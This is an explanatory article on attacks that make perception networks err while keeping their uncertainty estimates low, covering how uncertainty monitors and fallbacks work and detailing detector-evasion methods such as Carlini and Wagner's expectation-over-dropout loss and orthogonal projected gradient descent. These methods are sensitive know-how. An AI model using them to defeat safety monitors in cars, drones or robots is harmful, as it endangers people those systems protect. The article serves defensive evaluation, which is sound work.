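# Attacks that fool perception networks and their uncertainty estimates together

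## How an uncertainty alarm works and what defeats it

A perception network is a neural network that turns sensor data into labels, boxes around objects or a map of the scene. Cars, drones and robot arms act on this output, which is sometimes wrong. Engineers can therefore compute an uncertainty estimate for each prediction, a number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong. An uncertainty monitor compares this number with a threshold. If the number is above the threshold, the monitor rejects the prediction or triggers a fallback, such as slowing the car, landing the drone or handing control to a person.

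Engineers usually add an uncertainty alarm to catch problems that arise by chance, such as snow, darkness or an object unlike anything in the training data. Attacks are harder to catch, because an attacker who can alter the input can search for a version that the network gets wrong while the uncertainty estimate stays low, so the alarm never sounds. The difficulty of this search depends on what the estimate measures and on what the attacker knows and can change.

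### Putting a number on uncertainty

The cheapest estimate comes free with the prediction. A classifier's last layer produces one raw score $z_k$ for each of $K$ classes, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax confidence is the largest of these probabilities. It is unreliable on unfamiliar inputs because the exponential inflates the probability of the highest-scoring class. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) showed this in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* by rotating an image of a handwritten 1. LeNet, a small standard network, classified it as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, assigning quite high probability to these wrong digits.

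Predictive entropy takes in the whole distribution instead of its peak:

$$H[p] = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has probability 1, and it reaches its maximum of $\log K$ when all $K$ classes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the maximum for two classes is 0.69 nats. But if the probabilities come from a single softmax network that overstates the highest one, the entropy will be too low.

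Some methods use a single network but change what it computes. Distance-based methods measure how far an input lies from familiar examples. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which the network learns a centre for each class in its internal feature space, predicts the class with the nearest centre, and uses the distance to that centre as the uncertainty. The evidential networks of Sensoy and colleagues output a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. The uncertainty is $K/S$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $S$ is the total evidence plus $K$. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence, all for one class, $S$ is 50 and the uncertainty is 0.2.

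The other family compares several predictions for the same input. Many settings of a network's parameters fit the training data about equally well, but they tend to give different answers where those data are sparse. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units of a network while it learns. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off after training, runs the same image through the network many times and measures how much the outputs vary. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting weights, and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty estimate. Ensembles take more training but can be quicker to run. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) reports 2.5 milliseconds per image for an ensemble of five small driving networks and 13.6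 for 32 dropout passes.

Several predictions allow a finer diagnosis than one. Write $p_i$ for the distribution from the $i$-th member or dropout pass, $\bar p$ for the average of all $T$ of them, $y$ for the label and $\omega$ for the model's parameters. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, give the quantities that make up this sum:

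$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H[p_i]}_{\text{expected data uncertainty}} + \underbrace{I(y;\omega)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

The middle term is high when each member gives similar probabilities to more than one class, as with a scrawl that could be a 1 or a 7. More training data would not resolve that ambiguity. The last term, the mutual information between label and model, measures how much the true label would reveal about the right parameters. It is high when the members are individually confident but predict different labels, so it represents epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. Some monitors use the variance of the softmax probabilities instead. Smith and Gal show that this variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term in a series expansion of the mutual information, so the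 two usually rise and fall together.

A small example with five ensemble members and two classes illustrates the terms. Each row of the table gives the probability that each member assigns to the wrong class, and the uncertainties in nats.

| Probability of the wrong class, by member | Average | Total uncertainty | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
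| 0.59 from all five | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| 0.95 from all five | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.05 from all five | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

In the first row, the ensemble is wrong by three to two, and both the entropy and the mutual information are high. The second row has the same average and the same entropy, but the members don't disagree. The third and fourth rows matter to an attacker because their uncertainty figures are identical, although the ensemble is wrong in one and right in the other. The formulas can't distinguish these cases because they don't use the true label. They measure how spread out the predictions are and how well the members agree. On ordinary inputs, members that agree tend to be right, and the monitor relies on that correlation. An attacker therefore needs an input on which the members agree on the wrong answer.

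### A threshold and a fallback

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, write the monitor as a rule with a threshold $\tau$. For an uncertainty estimate $U(x)$ on input $x$:

$$\text{output}(x) = \begin{cases} \bar p(y \mid x) & \text{if } U(x) \le \tau \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A monitor that applies a threshold of $\tau = 0.5$ nats to total uncertainty would reject the first two rows of the table and accept the last two.

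Rejection only helps if the machine has something safe to do next. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, give the example of a delivery drone that lands when its vision becomes unreliable but must not land on a busy road. In their simulation, a controller that started planning the landing only after the vision had failed landed in the forbidden zone, while one that had kept a safe landing within reach all along avoided it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) calls for designers to set a response and a deadline for each monitored condition, because an alarm is useless once it is too late to intervene safely. The response can also be gradual. The robot controller in *ATOM-CBF* (2025) widens its allowance for perception error as epistemic uncertainty rises. This leaves an attacker no single threshold to stay below,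 but pushing the uncertainty estimate down would still narrow the safety margin.

Two rates describe how well a monitor works. The detection rate is the share of wrong predictions, or of approaching failures, that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that do. Lowering $\tau$ raises both. Sinha and colleagues note that an alarm that always sounds would trivially meet their safety condition but be useless. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores a monitor for runway detection on the dangerous images it filters out, the dangerous ones it lets through and the safe ones it wrongly rejects.

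Such monitors can work well when nobody is attacking the network. Grewal and colleagues recorded the uncertainty scores of steering networks during sunny simulated driving, fitted a statistical distribution to them, and used it to set the alarm threshold for a chosen false alarm rate. They then tested the monitors on runs with rain, fog, snow and darkness, and on deliberately faulty networks, with 265 failures in all. In the one to three seconds before a failure, an ensemble of five networks raised the alarm for 94% of failures on average, and 78% of its alarms were correct. Monte Carlo dropout with 32 passes caught 92% of failures, but only 37% of its alarms were correct. The experiment didn't include an attacker choosing images to keep the uncertainty score low, so these figures don't show how well the monitors would detect an attack.

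False alarms also put a limit on how sensitive a monitor can be. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, worked out the limit for simulated robot arms that stop and start over at every alarm. Below a break-even false alarm rate $f^*$ the monitor saves more than it costs:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{d \, c \, (T_f - t_d)}{C_{\text{false}}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of attempts that fail, $d$ the detection rate, $c$ the penalty for one time step, $T_f - t_d$ the number of steps that an early stop saves, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the extra penalty for an unnecessary restart. When failures are rare, the tolerable false-alarm rate is small. Even for an ideal detector that recognised every failure at once, it would be only 2.0 to 3.3%. A real monitor with a 5% target did worse than no monitor. The calculation counts time and restarts but not injuries, so the operator of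 a car would presumably accept far more false alarms. Even so, each unnecessary stop is a reason to raise $\tau$, and a higher $\tau$ makes it easier for an attacker to keep the uncertainty below it.

### How an attacker searches

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. In the standard setting, the attacker starts from a natural image $x$ and looks for a nearby image $x'$ that the network classifies differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition of "nearby": the distance between $x$ and $x'$ must not exceed a small number $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. Under the most common distance, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\epsilon$.

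The workhorse for finding such images is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on the true label $y$. Its gradient with respect to the image shows how changing each pixel would change the loss. PGD keeps only the sign of the gradient and moves every pixel by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss. If any pixel has moved too far, the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back into the allowed set $\mathcal{S}$ around the original, and the procedure repeats. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of full size $\epsilon$.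 Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were nearly the same every time. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. PGD is still the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

An attacker can replace the prediction loss $L$ in the update with any differentiable quantity, and most uncertainty estimates are differentiable. Monte Carlo dropout complicates this because its output changes randomly from one run to the next. Feng and colleagues recommend averaging the predictions over many runs and attacking the loss of the average. Averaging the gradients of the separate runs instead gives a weaker attack for the usual loss functions, and can make a defence look better than it is.

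A monitor that flags unusual inputs may not help against adversarial images. Dario and colleagues class these images as errors within the training distribution rather than as out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind the network was not trained on. Their input check compares an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with those of the training images, and changing each pixel by a few intensity levels would barely affect these measures.

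To change the whole image in this way, an attacker must be able to edit the camera's output. An adversarial patch doesn't require this. It is a printed or pasted pattern that covers one region of the scene and leaves the other pixels unchanged. Within that region, its colours can differ from the original as much as the printer allows. A patch can also make an object detector miss an object entirely, leaving no box to score. Carlini and colleagues concede that small-perturbation budgets match real threats badly, but they argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. A model that withstands small perturbations may still fail under realistic conditions, so success against PGD is weak evidence of safety against patches.

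The attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A white-box attack uses full access to the model's parameters. A transfer attack doesn't need that access, because the attacker computes the image on a substitute model and relies on the fact that images which fool one network often fool another. An attacker may have every parameter of the perception network without knowing that an alarm is attached to it. An adaptive attack is built with knowledge of the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker should move last, after the defender has fully specified the defence.

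A detector that catches most attacks by someone unaware of it can still fail against an attacker who adapts to it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested a handwritten-digit network with an extra output class for adversarial images. It flagged 98.5% of attacks that ignored the detector. When they attacked the defended network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average size of the change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, later broke thirteen published defences. Most of the inventors had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but those attacks were too weak. Carlini and colleagues therefore consider a test against unaware attackers a bare minimum. They let a defender keep some secrets, such as fresh randomness for each input, which would include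 the random choices in Monte Carlo dropout. But the attacker still knows how those choices are distributed and can average over their own samples.

### Agreement on the error

An attacker who wants only a wrong prediction often trips the alarm by accident. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) gives an example from the detection of landmines and unexploded ordnance. Uncertainty was 0.222 for a clean image and rose under the fast gradient sign method to 0.278 with a budget of 0.001, 0.434 with 0.01 and 0.555 with 0.05. *AEGIS* (2026), which tests an evidential classifier on whole-image and patch attacks separately, also reports higher entropy for attacked images than for clean ones. These results suggest that uncertainty could help detect attacks.

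The five-member ensemble shows why the rise in uncertainty can be temporary. Before the attack, every member gives the wrong class a probability of 0.05, and the mutual information is zero. Partway through, three of the five have flipped, and the mutual information is 0.48 nats. If the attacker continues until the last two flip, it returns to zero. Ledda and colleagues describe the same two stages in attacks on Monte Carlo dropout, where the variance grows while the prediction turns from right to wrong, then shrinks as the wrong class gains a larger lead. An attack that stops at the first wrong label stops near the point of greatest disagreement, so it makes the monitor look more effective than a longer attack would.

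Some attackers leave the prediction alone and falsify only the uncertainty, lowering it to create overconfidence or raising it to force needless fallbacks. The joint attack is the one that defeats the alarm as an alarm. It looks for a change $\delta$ within the budget that meets two conditions together:

$$\|\delta\| \le \epsilon, \qquad \arg\max_k \, \bar p_k(x+\delta) \ne y, \qquad U(x+\delta) \le \tau$$

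For entropy and mutual information, meeting the first condition largely meets the second. Smith and Gal split total entropy into two terms, one of which is mutual information, and note that neither can be negative, so mutual information can never exceed total entropy. Suppose the attacker raises the average probability of one wrong class. With two classes, an average of 0.95 gives an entropy of 0.20 nats, so mutual information cannot exceed 0.20 nats, however the members' individual probabilities vary. At 0.99 the limit is 0.06 nats, and none of the five members can then be below 0.95. The attacker therefore does not need to model the disagreement between members. Ledda and colleagues judge distance-based estimates to be even more vulnerable, because moving an input towards the centre of a wrong class both changes the label and lowers the uncertainty.

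An evaluation of the joint attack must count only the wrong predictions that get past the monitor. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) applies this criterion in training, aiming for a low error rate among the attacked inputs that the classifier accepts at a set acceptance rate. In any given case, the allowed perturbation may be too small for the attack to succeed. Changing the predictions of all the members of an ensemble takes a larger perturbation than changing those of a bare majority, and Ledda and colleagues observe that an early attack of this type needed a notably large one.

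## 2017: dropout variance as an attack detector, and the attack that evaded it

Attacks often raise a network's uncertainty as a side effect, and one of the first detectors relied on this. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) proposed using Monte Carlo dropout to flag an image as an attack if the network's outputs for it varied too much. Later that year, Carlini and Wagner produced images that passed this check and still got the wrong label. Their first attempt failed because they had chosen a loss that gradient descent could not minimize.

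### Variance under dropout

Feinman and colleagues assumed that natural images fill only a thin region of the space of possible pixel values, and they call this region the data manifold. An attacker changes an image's pixels without changing what it shows, which should move it outside that region. The network has seen no training images there, so its answer should vary depending on which units dropout switches off. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) proposed much the same idea, using predictive entropy instead of variance, and supported it with what it calls initial results.

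The variance measure of Feinman and colleagues is

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i^{\top} p_i \; - \; \bar p^{\top} \bar p$$

where $p_i$ and $\bar p$ are again the class probabilities from pass $i$ and their average, and $T$ is 50. In words, it is the variance of each class's probability across the passes, added up over the classes. It is zero when every pass gives the same probabilities, and a single dissenter can raise it a lot. Suppose there are two classes and 30 passes. If 29 passes give the wrong class a probability of 0.95 and one gives it 0.05, $U$ is 0.052. The passes don't even have to disagree about the label: if half of them give the wrong class 0.95 and the other half 0.75, $U$ is 0.02.

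To test whether attacks raise the dropout variance, Feinman and colleagues attacked images that their networks had classified correctly and compared each image's variance before and after. The table gives the share of images whose variance rose on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes).

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method (one large step) | 92.2% | 74.7% |
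| Many small steps, stopping at the first wrong label | 99.2% | 83.4% |
| Many small steps, continuing well past the first wrong label | 60.7% | 4.0% |
| JSMA (changes a few pixels at a time until the label is wrong) | 98.7% | 93.5% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, in a version that changes few pixels | 98.5% | 92.9% |

The original proposal therefore already contained evidence of its main weakness. When the attack on CIFAR-10 continued past the first wrong label, 96% of the images ended up with a variance no higher than before. The attack didn't use the detector and only required a larger change to the image, with an average size of 2.14 instead of 0.48.

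Feinman and colleagues also measured density, which is how close an image's features in the last hidden layer are to those of training images with the predicted label. Density fell in 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images for which the attack had continued past the boundary, so it compensated for the weakness of variance on those images. A detector combining the two measures reached an area under the curve of 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The area under the curve is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Carlini and Wagner tested density and variance as separate detectors, and density did badly against their own attack. For 80% of CIFAR-10 images, the nearest adversarial image had a higher density than the original, although the attack was not designed to raise it.

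An engineer cannot set a threshold or predict the false alarm rate from an area under the curve alone. Feinman and colleagues published curves but no separate detection and false alarm rates, as *The Odds are Odd* (2019) points out. The usual figures for the variance check come from Carlini and Wagner, who rebuilt it with 30 passes and a threshold of $\tau = 0.02$. On MNIST it caught 96% of images made with the fast gradient sign method and JSMA, and raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. Ledda and colleagues attribute the 96% to CIFAR-10 and say the detector rejects images with variance below the threshold, but Carlini and Wagner report the figure for MNIST, and the detector rejects images with variance above the threshold.

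### A stronger attack that ignored the detector

Carlini and Wagner regard the fast gradient sign method and JSMA as weak attacks and advise against relying on them to evaluate a defence. Their own attack sets no perturbation budget. It looks for the smallest change that turns an image $x$ into one that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(x'), \qquad \ell(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'), \; -\kappa\Big)$$

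Here $z_i$ is the raw score of class $i$. The distortion is the Euclidean distance $\|x'-x\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The loss $\ell$ compares the target's score with the highest score among the other classes. It falls until the target leads by a margin $\kappa$ and then stays flat. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If $c$ is too small, the distance term dominates and the label doesn't change, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The attack finds a suitable value by binary search. Because the distortion can grow as needed, a useful defence may raise the average distortion even where the attack still succeeds.

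The variance check still worked fairly well against an attacker who did not know about it. On MNIST, it caught 75% of the images from the stronger attack, down from 96% for the weak attacks. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95%. Other detectors in the same study did worse. One used a second neural network to inspect the classifier's inner layers and had caught 99% of the weak attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of the stronger attack's images, with false alarms on 28% of harmless images.

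Feinman and colleagues' own table makes the 95% less reassuring. An attack that minimises distortion goes only as far past the class boundary as $\kappa$ requires. The long-running attack in the table went deeper into the wrong class, and on the same kind of image it hardly ever raised the variance.

### The loss that failed

Carlini and Wagner then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. They began with a construction that had worked against detectors built from a second network: fold the alarm into the classifier as an additional class, and attack the result. With $K$ ordinary classes, the combined scores are

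$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{if } i \le K \\ \big(1 + U(x) - \tau\big) \cdot \max_j z_j(x) & \text{if } i = K+1 \end{cases}$$

When $U(x)$ is above the threshold, the factor in brackets is greater than one and the alarm class gets the highest score; when $U(x)$ is below it, an ordinary class does. A joint attack therefore needs an image that $G$ assigns to a wrong ordinary class, because that image has both fooled the classifier and passed the detector.

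The construction is correct in theory, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the scale of the gradients. The attack works on raw scores, while the variance $U$ is computed from softmax probabilities, and they found no value of $c$ that worked for both.

The mismatch comes from the softmax function. With two classes, a probability $p$ changes with the raw scores at a rate of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. Suppose one dropout pass gives the attacker's target class a probability near zero while the other passes give it a high one. That pass causes most of the variance, so the attack has to change it. But a small change to the image barely moves its probability, so the gradient of $U$ is almost zero where the attacker needs it most. Raising $c$ to compensate also inflates the other terms in parts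 of the search where their gradients are already large.

### The loss that worked

The successful attack left $U$ and $\tau$ out of the loss altogether. Carlini and Wagner drew $M$ random dropout patterns, froze each into an ordinary network with its own raw scores $z^{(m)}$, and added up the original loss over all of them:

$$\ell'(x') = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z^{(m)}_i(x') - z^{(m)}_t(x'), \; -\kappa\Big)$$

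In their conference talk, Carlini and Wagner describe the change in one line, which replaces the network's loss with its expected value over the randomness. If $M$ is large enough and all $M$ sampled networks predict class $t$, another pass with a new random pattern will very probably predict it too.

This loss avoids the flat regions because it uses raw scores throughout. Once a sampled network scores the target higher by the margin $\kappa$, its term contributes nothing more to the gradient, so the remaining steps work on the networks that have not reached the margin. This produces low variance without an explicit variance term in the loss. With two classes, a lead of 3 in the raw scores corresponds to a probability of 0.953. If every pass gives the target at least that probability, the probabilities can differ by no more than 0.047, and $U$ cannot exceed about 0.001, which is below the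 threshold of 0.02.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector that had still caught 60% of the images made with the combined loss.

On MNIST, evading the detector raised the average distortion from 2.05, for an unprotected network, to 3.68. If the distortion were spread evenly over a digit's 784 pixels, each pixel would change by about 13% of the range between black and white, up from about 7%. The 3.68 figure is close to the 3.81 that Carlini and Wagner needed to evade the density check on MNIST. They judged that at that size a person begins to see that something is wrong with the image.

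On CIFAR-10 the distortion grew about fivefold but remained imperceptible, because fooling an unprotected CIFAR-10 network takes only about a tenth of the distortion needed on MNIST, and each photograph has 3,072 colour values over which to spread it. Even after the fivefold increase, the typical value changes by about 2% of its range. An early draft of the paper put the increase at 95%.

The colour photographs are a better guide to camera images than the MNIST digits, but still a poor one because they are only 32 by 32 pixels. Carlini and Wagner expected larger photographs to be easier to attack. They noted that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel can be enough to change the label a network gives an image from ImageNet, a database of full-sized photographs. They also warned against drawing conclusions from MNIST alone, since another of the ten detectors had worked there only because the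 border pixels of MNIST images are nearly always black. Neither dataset comes from a moving camera, and the attacker edits the pixels directly.

### When a failed attack shows little

If Carlini and Wagner had stopped at the combined loss, they would have reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks by someone with full knowledge of it. They described the failure in detail to show how hard it can be to choose a usable loss. When a defender tries only one adaptive attack and it fails, the reason may be a weak attack rather than a strong detector.

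In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) gave a general explanation of why such attacks fail. Attackers usually add the classifier's loss and the detector's score, with a weight $\lambda$. They don't know the right weight in advance, and the best weight may change during the search. A badly weighted attack can use up its perturbation budget pushing the detector's score far below the threshold while the classifier still gives the correct label. The paper calls this perturbation waste.

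Their remedy is to work on one condition at a time. While the label is not yet the one the attacker wants, each step follows the gradient of the classifier's loss. Once the label is right for the attacker, the steps follow the gradient of the detector's score. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so that each step would undo the one before. A refined version therefore removes the conflicting part. If $\nabla L$ is the classifier's gradient and $\nabla g$ the detector's, a step against the detector uses

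$$\nabla g - \frac{\nabla g \cdot \nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|^2} \, \nabla L$$

which lowers the detector's score while leaving the classifier's loss roughly unchanged. With this method they defeated four published detectors that nobody had broken before. The classifiers' accuracy fell to zero, and the detectors did worse than random guessing at telling attacked images from clean ones. The inventors of one of these detectors had reported that attacks on it succeeded 2% of the time. Under the same limit on the size of the change, the new attack succeeded every time at a false alarm rate of 5%. None of the four was a dropout detector, but the difficulty of meeting two conditions with one gradient is the same.

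Attacks whose loss doesn't match the defence still make defences look stronger than they are. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, examined a defence that gives every class a dummy twin. The classifier learns to assign attacked images to the twin, and at run time the system translates the twin back into the true class. A standard attack pushes the image away from the true class, often into the twin, so the final answer is still correct. Under that attack, the classifier kept 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per colour value. When Yu and colleagues changed the loss to push away from both the true class and its twin, accuracy fell to 29.52%.

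A smaller mismatch, between the score an attack targets and the score a detector uses, can also affect the results. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that uses two scores, both based on inconsistencies between a network's layers. When the detector used only one score, at a false alarm rate of 50%, the system's accuracy under attack was 64.5% if the attacker targeted the other score and 46.5% if the attacker targeted the one in use. Accuracy also depended heavily on the permitted false alarm rate. Under a separate attack on both scores, the system with the full detector was 80.8% accurate at a false alarm rate of 50% but 33.7% accurate at 5%. Carlini and Wagner had asked researchers to report detection at a false alarm rate of 1%, because a useful detector would probably need to stay well below that.

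### Randomness and transfer

Carlini and Wagner broke all ten detectors in their study, but they called dropout the most effective defence against their attacks on MNIST. Evading most of the other detectors required little or no additional change to the image. To evade dropout, the attacker needed an image that would fool networks whose random dropout patterns had not yet been drawn. They concluded that this randomness made evasion about as difficult as transferring an attack to a model with unknown parameters.

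Attack images computed to evade the dropout detector on one model usually worked on a second model too. Carlini and Wagner trained two models on different parts of the training data, computed attack images on one and tried them on the other, which had its own dropout detector. The images succeeded 90% of the time. Raising the average distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased the success rate to 98%. Hiding the parameters of the network and its detector therefore added little protection if the attacker knew the method and had similar data. In a separate test without a detector, images computed on a single network needed a distortion of 5.1 to transfer at the same 98% rate. Averaging over many dropout networks may have helped the images transfer, though the two tests were not designed for this comparison.

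Carlini and Wagner allowed that a randomised detector might work if someone found a way to stop attacks transferring between models. Because of its relative success, dropout remained a benchmark for a long time. *The Odds are Odd* compared its own detector with dropout because, by its account, Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors that was not completely broken. Other researchers later asked whether more faithful Bayesian networks would detect attacks better.

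Randomness itself may contribute little to robustness. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) modified three defences that add random noise to the image so that they reused the same noise every time. Two were about as robust as before. The third, which cleans the image with a generative model, fell from 88% accuracy under attack to 67%, but alternating between three fixed noise patterns restored it to 88%. One of the defences takes a majority vote over noisy copies, and Lucas and colleagues attribute its robustness to combining several predictions, since an attacker has to fool most of them together. They did not test dropout, but the same explanation fits the extra distortion that Carlini and Wagner measured, and it holds whether or not the defender draws new dropout patterns each time.

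Fresh randomness also gives an attacker more chances to succeed by repeating the same image. If a randomised system handles an attack image correctly with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, it handles all $N$ attempts correctly with probability $p^N$. At 98% per attempt, the chance of at least one error in 50 attempts is 64%. If the randomness is fixed, the system always gives the same answer to the same image, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker. How much this matters for a robot depends on whether one wrong frame can cause harm, and on whether the monitor judges each frame separately or combines several before it acts.

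## 2017 to 2024: whether Bayesian networks notice attacks

Monte Carlo dropout is a cheap stand-in for a larger idea, the Bayesian neural network. An ordinary network has one setting of its parameters. A Bayesian network keeps every setting $\omega$, weighted by how plausible the training data $\mathcal{D}$ make it, and averages the predictions:

$$\bar p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \omega)\, p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\omega$$

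The weighting $p(\omega \mid \mathcal{D})$ is called the posterior, and nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network, so engineers approximate it. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples parameter settings by a guided random walk, and its samples would match the posterior if it ran for long enough. Researchers treat it as the gold standard, but it is far too slow for large networks. Variational inference is faster because it fits a simpler distribution to the posterior. Dropout counts as a crude version of variational inference.

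Carlini and Wagner had evaded only a crude version of Bayesian uncertainty. In 2017 and 2018, several groups argued that Bayesian uncertainty could still expose attacks. Most of their evidence came from tests with weak attacks, and some of it came from faulty code.

### Why plausible models should disagree

The argument relies on Feinman and colleagues' assumption that attacked images lie outside the thin region of natural images. Plausible parameter settings should give different predictions for such images, so the mutual information should be high.

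Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a proof. Take two classes, and call a prediction confident if one class gets a probability above 0.9. The proof needs two assumptions:

- Every plausible network classifies every training image correctly with probability 1. It does the same for every version of the image produced by a change that leaves the label alone, such as a small shift.
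- Around each of these images is a small neighbourhood in which the average prediction stays confident and correct. Everywhere else, the mutual information exceeds 0.325 nats, which is the entropy of a 90:10 prediction.

The network correctly labels any input inside a neighbourhood. For an input outside, the mutual information exceeds 0.325 nats. The entropy is at least as large, so neither class can reach a probability of 0.9. The network therefore never assigns a probability of 0.9 or more to the wrong class.

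The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which comes close to assuming that the network is uncertain wherever its label could be wrong. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they did not prove such a network exists, and they note that some Bayesian models become uncertain too slowly, or not at all, as inputs move away from the data.

The first assumption is also hard to satisfy. In an earlier experiment, other researchers trained a network on 50 million points from two concentric spheres, one sphere per class, and it still misclassified some points on those spheres. Gal and Smith reply that a network built to ignore rotations would avoid these errors, because one training point would determine the label of every point on its sphere. They concede that it is very difficult to say which changes to a real image leave its label unchanged.

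They then tested the idea with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 5,000 synthetic images of the digits 0, 1 and 4. With a budget of 0.2 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a strong iterative attack changed 32% of the Bayesian network's labels and 97% of an ordinary network's. Random noise of the same size changed 23% of the Bayesian network's labels. On the ordinary network, the average entropy of attacked images fell from 0.45 at a budget of 0.1, where about half the labels had changed, to 0.03 at 0.2. On the Bayesian network, it kept rising over the same range, from 0.47 to 0.59.

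This is the best early result for Bayesian networks, but the attack was handicapped because it computed each gradient from one newly sampled network instead of from the average prediction that decides the label.

### Early tests on digits and pets

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared four approximate Bayesian networks on MNIST, including one based on dropout. They used only the one-step fast gradient sign method, but computed its gradient from the average of 100 sampled predictions. All four networks lost accuracy quickly. As the attack grew larger, their uncertainty rose on all three measures used: entropy, mutual information and the share of sampled predictions that disagreed with the most common label. Attack images computed on a separate ordinary network had the same effect.

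The networks' uncertainty looked much the same for attacked images as for images with random noise, which Rawat and colleagues took as a sign that the networks detected both as unfamiliar. But some networks were confident about pure noise if its pixel statistics resembled those of MNIST, so unfamiliarity alone was evidently not enough to make them uncertain.

Smith and Gal compared two uncertainty measures that a monitor could use, entropy and mutual information. They tested them on blended pairs of digits. Blending the pixels gives an unnatural double exposure, while blending the codes that an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) assigns to the digits gives a plausible digit of uncertain identity. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information peaked only for the double exposures. Smith and Gal preferred mutual information because a monitor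 based on entropy would raise false alarms on natural images that are merely ambiguous.

They then tested a large pretrained network, with dropout before its final layer, on photographs of cats and dogs. The table gives the area under the curve for telling attacked images from harmless ones, some with added noise. The attack budget was 5 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.

| Attack on the dropout network | Entropy | Mutual information |
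|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Many small steps | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Many small steps with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |

An area of 0.5 is chance, so mutual information helped somewhat, but entropy did worse than chance. Its area of 0.07 means that an attacked image had lower entropy than a harmless one about 93% of the time. The network was more confident about attacked images than about real photographs.

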